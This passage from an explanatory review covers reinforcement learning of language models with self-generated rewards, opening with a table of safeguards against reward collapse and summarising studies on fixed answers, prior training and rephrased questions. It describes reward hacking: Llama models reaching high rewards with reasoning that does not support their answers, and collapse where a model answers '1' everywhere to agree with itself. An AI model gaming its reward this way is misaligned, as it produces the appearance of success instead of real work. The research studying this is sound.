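| Stop when accuracy peaks on a small set of held-out problems | Yes, for 1% of the problems | Accuracy stayed near its best on other tests |
| Use fixed majority answers from the original model | No | Training was stable, with accuracy comparable to the original method |
| Train only on the easiest third of the problems | Optional | No collapse in three passes, with accuracy comparable to training on correct answers for the full set |

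For the third safeguard, the researchers ranked problems either by the model's true accuracy or by the size of its majority, and both rankings worked. The reward soon settled at about 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. The researchers warn that a collapse could still occur with longer training.

Fixed answers prevent the model from changing its own target, but they also preserve the original model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found that such answers were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but rewards based on them reproduced much less of the update from correct rewards. The two studies used different models and training set-ups, so the size of this drawback may vary.

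The model's earlier training also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models could improve on new maths and science problems with rewards calculated without correct answers, whereas Llama models generally failed to. Llama models also reached high rewards faster, often with reasoning that didn't support their answers. After further training on maths texts and worked reasoning, a small Llama model could also improve through reinforcement learning.

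*Co-rewarding* (2025) adds rephrased questions that keep the same answers to the reward calculation. With this method, the majority answer's accuracy stayed stable for three Qwen models on both the original and the rephrased questions, while it fell sharply under plain majority voting. Rephrasing makes it harder for a model to earn a reward from an answer that depends on the wording, but it doesn't remove the incentive to collapse, since a model that answers 1 to every question also agrees with itself on every rephrasing.
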